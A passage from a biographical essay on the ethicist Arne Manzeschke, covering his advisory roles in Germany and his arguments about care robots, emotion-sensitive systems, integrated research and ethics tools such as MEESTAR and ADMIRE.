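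## Munich, Nuremberg and advice to public bodies

When Manzeschke led the federal study in 2012, he was already working in Munich at the TTN institute. He also worked for the Bavarian church's office there for ethics and anthropology in health care. By June 2016 he was professor of anthropology and ethics at the Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg, a Protestant university of applied sciences. IxTheo links him to TTN and the professorship but dates neither, and it is also unclear when his work for the church office began or ended. On the slides for a talk in Berlin, Manzeschke (2019) put "Ethics and anthropology in health care" beside the name of the Nuremberg university. This wording exactly matches the church office's field, so he may have held both posts at once.

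His publications from these years suggest what the church wanted from him. According to Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg, he and Stephan Schleissing debated in the Bavarian church's magazine in 2012 whether organ donation is a civic duty. In 2014 he wrote there about the church's new guide to transplantation, under the heading "No general right or wrong". With Dominik Kemmer he published several papers on ethical case discussions, in which the people looking after a patient meet with a moderator to settle a difficult decision, often near the end of the patient's life.

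He has stayed in Nuremberg. *Konferenzband Zukunft der Pflege 2026* (Iftner, Pollak and colleagues, 2026) lists him in March 2026 as head of the university's institute for nursing research, gerontology and ethics. His subject had shifted long before then. His own list of lectures has 32 entries for 2019. Judging by the titles, 27 concern digital technology, robots or AI, and only one concerns economisation, the topic of many of his lectures ten years earlier.

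### Which bodies he advised

Several of these audiences were public bodies, and he usually spoke to them as a guest. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, invited him to two of its annual meetings. He spoke about medical machines and care robots at the June 2017 meeting on autonomous systems. In June 2019 he was one of three speakers in a forum on robots and images of old age.

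On 13 May 2019 he gave a statement on AI in nursing to the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI. Parliament had set up the commission in 2018, with seats split equally between members of parliament and outside experts, according to TMF, a medical research association. Its job was to work out where the state needed to act. Manzeschke was presumably a witness rather than a member, since his list records only a statement. That October he took part in a workshop at the Bundestag on what technical standards can do for the ethics of AI.

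Manzeschke probably sat on an ethics commission for preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), the testing of embryos created by artificial fertilisation before transfer to the womb. German law permits the test only in narrow cases, chiefly a high risk of serious hereditary disease, and an ethics commission must approve each application. In November 2018 he gave a talk in Tutzing titled "Had we reckoned with this? Experiences from the PGD ethics commission". The "we" suggests that he was a member, most likely of the Bavarian commission. Two weeks earlier he had joined a panel in Hanover on when a risk of "serious hereditary disease" exists, the question such a commission has to decide. The lecture title is weak evidence of membership, however, and doesn't show when he served or what part he played in any decision.

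His role in Societas Ethica, a European society for research in ethics, is similarly unclear. He co-edited the proceedings of its 2011 and 2014 conferences and edited those of 2019, when the society met in Tutzing to discuss "digital humanity". A society's officers often do this kind of editing, but his publication list doesn't show whether he held an office.

### Assistance, relationship, cooperation

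The clearest record of his views on care robots is the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pflege* (2019), the transcript of the June 2019 meeting, which includes his talk and the argument that followed.

Manzeschke began by asking what people encounter when they encounter a robot. He took his answer from Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher who tried in a 1928 book to explain how plants, animals and human beings differ. For Plessner, a living body produces and maintains its own boundary, while a stone ends where its material ends or where somebody cuts it. Human beings also have their purpose in their own existence. A robot, like a chair, gets its purpose from people and does not produce or maintain its own boundary.

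Plessner also held that people live in an outer world of bodies, an inner world of their own experience, and a *Mitwelt*, a world they share with others and that forms them. A robot that hands someone a glass is a body in the outer world, but if it also asks how they slept, it may seem to belong in the *Mitwelt*. Manzeschke left open which of these two worlds the robot belongs to, but said that where people place it affects how they treat it and what they expect of it.

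He then described what he called an ABC of assistance, *Beziehung* (relationship) and cooperation. Assistance replaces help as people know it, but without the human factor. Robots can fetch things, monitor people, and help them move or find their way. People may even welcome the absence of another human being when the situation is embarrassing.

Some robots offer social and emotional interaction, and people respond to it. But Manzeschke argued that in a relationship each person accepts the other as an end in themselves, which a robot cannot do because it has no inner life from which to recognise anybody. He didn't conclude that a robot is merely a tool, since it plainly affects the person using it. He also wondered whether such machines ought to offer some resistance, because people mature by negotiating with one another, and a companion that only ever adapts gives them nothing to negotiate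 with.

Manzeschke noted that the research ministry had become fond of the term "cooperation partner", and asked what we would then have to recognise such a partner as. He wanted to understand what these machines are before anyone based a practice on the term.

Seven weeks earlier, in Munich, he had given a lecture titled "Can intelligent robots care?" The Berlin talk implies that they can't, at least if caring includes recognising the person being cared for. This is a strong argument against selling a robot as a friend. The argument matters much less for a machine that lifts people out of bed, and it doesn't show that a lonely person gets nothing from a robotic seal.

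Manzeschke also returned to the question of who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. A manufacturer delivers a robot with general settings, somebody adapts it to one person at home, and the system then keeps learning. Neither the builder nor the user knows exactly what it learns. He called this a gap in freedom that is also a gap in responsibility. In the earlier example of the missed fall, somebody had chosen how sensitive the software should be. If the software had instead made itself less sensitive because the woman kept dismissing alarms, nobody would have chosen that setting. He said that people must discuss the gap and shape it, but he did not say who should fill it.

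### Objections from the audience and the panel

Constanze Giese, a nurse and moral theologian in the audience, attacked a premise of the meeting, the link between robots and an ageing population. She thought it made old people look quite different from everyone else and all alike in their needs. She said we wouldn't do this with children. She added that hotel guests had, as far as she knew, rejected a robot that brought drinks at night, yet we expect old people to be grateful that anyone bothers with them.

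Manzeschke agreed and added an economic explanation. In many of the projects he had accompanied, "we are developing something for old people" served as a moral justification. He said the market doesn't produce such devices by itself, so the appeal to need creates a market where there was none. This resembles his earlier criticism of hospitals. It was also an awkward point for him to make, because he had spent years running ethics workshops for these projects.

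The chair of the forum, Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl, asked whether some devices help carers more than the people they care for. Manzeschke saw little wrong with that, and asked why people should have to ruin their backs before they get an exoskeleton. But he distrusted the promise that carers would finally have time for the essential part of their work, because nobody knows exactly what that is.

Another participant asked what intentions a robot has when it cooperates. Manzeschke replied that it has none, if intention means consciously directing one's mind towards something. He said that sensor data trigger sequences of actions, which can vary, and that people designed the robot to work that way. Helmut Becker, a developer, objected that developers put great effort into getting feedback from users. Manzeschke said he had been talking about robots, not developers, but insisted that what people write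 into a robot is not identical to what it then does.

Mark Schweda, an ethicist from Oldenburg who was also on the panel, accepted this but denied that it was peculiar to AI, saying that ordinary designers also unintentionally build in crude assumptions about old age. The third speaker, Cordula Endter of the German Centre of Gerontology, called it a fallacy to think that anything in AI comes to act without human authorship. If they are right, the responsibility gap is less new than Manzeschke made it sound, and one can often find the author. That would not close the gap, because one can know who built a learning system without knowing what it has learned since.

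Manzeschke left the others to answer a man who asked whether giving social tasks to robots prepares the ground for dehumanising the way people live together. Manzeschke had raised nearly the same question in his 2011 essay. The man had also said that robots need maintenance, not care. Schweda picked up the word "maintenance" and recalled a study of an assistance system in people's homes. The users had especially liked that somebody came regularly to service it and that they could have a chat.

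### Technical provision or human care

In February 2019 Manzeschke gave a lecture in Vienna titled "Technical provision or human care – that would be the false alternative". The German word for "provision" here is *Versorgung*, which can mean supplying people with what they need, and the word for "care" is *Sorge*, which also means concern for them. Many Germans evidently saw the two as alternatives. In a survey that the Ethics Council's chair quoted in June, 80.8 per cent expected robots to leave people in need of care with less human attention.

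His other statements suggest why he rejected the choice. At the Ethics Council he spoke of "robotics in care" and explicitly not of "care robots". On this view, people still provide the care, and the machine is one part of how they do it.

Helma Bleses, a nursing scientist from Fulda, presented a case that afternoon which illustrates this better than anything in his own talk. Her project had put telepresence robots (screens on wheels) into the homes of people with dementia. A daughter in Berlin steers one around her mother's living room and calls out. The mother comes in from the kitchen with her tea, sits down in her armchair and talks to her. The robot makes the visit possible, but the visit would be pointless if the daughter weren't taking part.

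But only the relatives can operate the device, and the person at home cannot refuse a call. Participants could still avoid one by leaving the room, and the team also saw people hang a coat over the robot or unplug it at its charging station. The project's staff then had to drive out and plug it in again, which comes rather close to the domination Manzeschke warned of in 2010.

He was harder on the nursing profession in an interview before a Vienna symposium on AI, reported in katholisch.at's *Pflege der Zukunft braucht "intelligenten Mix aus Mensch und Technik"*. He found "a lot of reluctance and ignorance" about technology in the sector. With too few staff and a growing need for care, he said, it is an illusion to think that nursing, because it is about people, can do without technology. He said nurses should help research and develop the devices, and mentioned intelligent beds and transport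 systems that already take over simple logistical work.

He still opposed replacing carers. He said no robot could do complex nursing, and no system could work with its hands and respond with empathy at the same time. Better engineering could one day prove that wrong, but his other argument doesn't depend on engineering. He argued that people learn what it means to be there for another person and take responsibility by looking after someone. If carers neglect this side of their work, society may in the long run lose empathy and the ability to persevere. He pointed to numerous studies on how human attention affects healing, but to none that supported this larger fear.

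In the same interview he said that technology should give people time to turn towards those in need of care. This is hard to reconcile with his distrust of the same promise in 2019, unless somebody protects the time saved, which an intelligent bed can't do. Under the flat rates he had criticised in Bayreuth, a hospital might just as well use that time to cut a post.

At the Ethics Council's closing panel, a woman in the audience asked whether a robot isn't better than no care at all, even at the risk of losing human contact. The gerontologist Andreas Kruse answered that one should not mention the nursing shortage and robots together, and that politicians must first provide qualified staff. Manzeschke, who wasn't on the panel, did mention the shortage and robots together in the interview. His position is more realistic than Kruse's, but it also lets a government more easily buy machines and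 put off hiring.

### Machines that respond to feelings

In 2016 Manzeschke, Galia Assadi and two colleagues published "Functional emotions and emotional functionality", a paper on the role of emotions in dealings between people and technology. The title captures the difficulty that a robot smiles because someone decided that smiling would be useful, whereas a person smiles for many reasons. Manzeschke and Assadi returned to the subject in a 2019 handbook article.

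The most practical result was a set of ethical guidelines he wrote with Isabel Dziobek and Ulrike Lucke for emotion-sensitive training systems for autistic people. These systems try to detect what a user is feeling, for instance from the face, and adjust the exercise to match. The guidelines appeared in 2017 in a computer science series, where developers were more likely to see them. That September he also held a workshop in Cologne with EMOTISK, a project funded by the research ministry and working on such systems.

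Self-conception, the MEESTAR dimension that participants found hardest, is surely central here. Someone who practises reading faces may find conversations at work less exhausting. But a program that rewards the expected reaction also sets a standard for normal reactions, which the user cannot dispute within the program.

In 2019 he and ten co-authors published a paper on AI-based voice assistants in everyday life. It set out open research questions about them in computer science, psychology, ethics and law. The paper came out three years before ChatGPT, and he doesn't seem to have written a comparable one on generative AI. His argument about recognition would apply to a chatbot at least as well as to a robot, since a chatbot offers little except conversation.

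### Integrated research

In the voice assistant paper, several disciplines worked on one question before there was a product to judge. Manzeschke and the philosopher Bruno Gransche argue for a similar approach called integrated research, in which ethics, law and social science shape a technology from the start instead of only commenting on it. In a MEESTAR workshop, the ethicist usually joins a project that already has funding and a device. He can ask for an off switch, but it is rather late to ask whether older people wanted the device.

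In 2020 the two edited a volume on the idea, *Das geteilte Ganze*. *Geteilt* means both "divided" and "shared", so the title can describe both the problem and the hope. The introduction presents integrated research as a research programme, and the subtitle of the final chapter calls it "coming", so the editors evidently didn't think it existed yet. The research ministry had also taken up the term. Manzeschke chaired a session at its conference on integrated research in Berlin in 2018 and spoke at the second, in Leipzig, in 2019.

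An ethicist who joins a project earlier has more influence, but may find it harder than an outsider would to tell the others to stop, because someone who has helped write the funding application has a stake in the project's success. Integrated research therefore doesn't remove the suspicion that ethics serves as a fig leaf, which Manzeschke himself raised in 2015.

Manzeschke's *Genauer hinsehen* ("Looking more closely") appeared in his university's own series in 2022. *ADMIRE* (2025), by Assadi, Manzeschke and colleagues, presents an analytic tool to help people find their bearings in digitalised living environments. The colleagues came from the Technical University of Braunschweig and from Volkswagen. One of them, the Braunschweig researcher Jochen Steil, had written with Manzeschke in 2019 about robots in operating theatres.

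They presented ADMIRE in Nuremberg in May 2025, at a conference on AI in nursing that Manzeschke opened with two colleagues. The conference programme, Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), also lists a lecture on the ethics of AI in nursing by Constanze Giese, who had criticised him from the audience in Berlin.

In March 2026 he gave a keynote in Nuremberg on why the digital transformation of nursing needs ethics. In the abstract he borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in a dock. Manzeschke adds that the sailors can't tell from a distance whether the harbour they are heading for will meet their expectations. Society has to decide what it wants care to be while technology is already changing care, and before anyone can foresee all the consequences.

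He therefore wants people to have time and a safe environment to reflect on digital technology, try it out and evaluate it, from the first research to the disposal of the device. The abstract doesn't mention language models, though other contributors to the conference examined how such models handle autonomy and care in ethical questions from nursing.

It ends with a demand that nursing use tools such as MEESTAR and ADMIRE systematically, and that they be developed further, validated and certified. This is surprising, because the team that designed MEESTAR expected different groups to reach different judgements, so it is hard to say what one would validate it against. A certificate could also ease developers' consciences even more than the checklists Manzeschke had rejected, and a manufacturer's brochure could easily blur the difference between certifying a tool and certifying a product examined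 with it.
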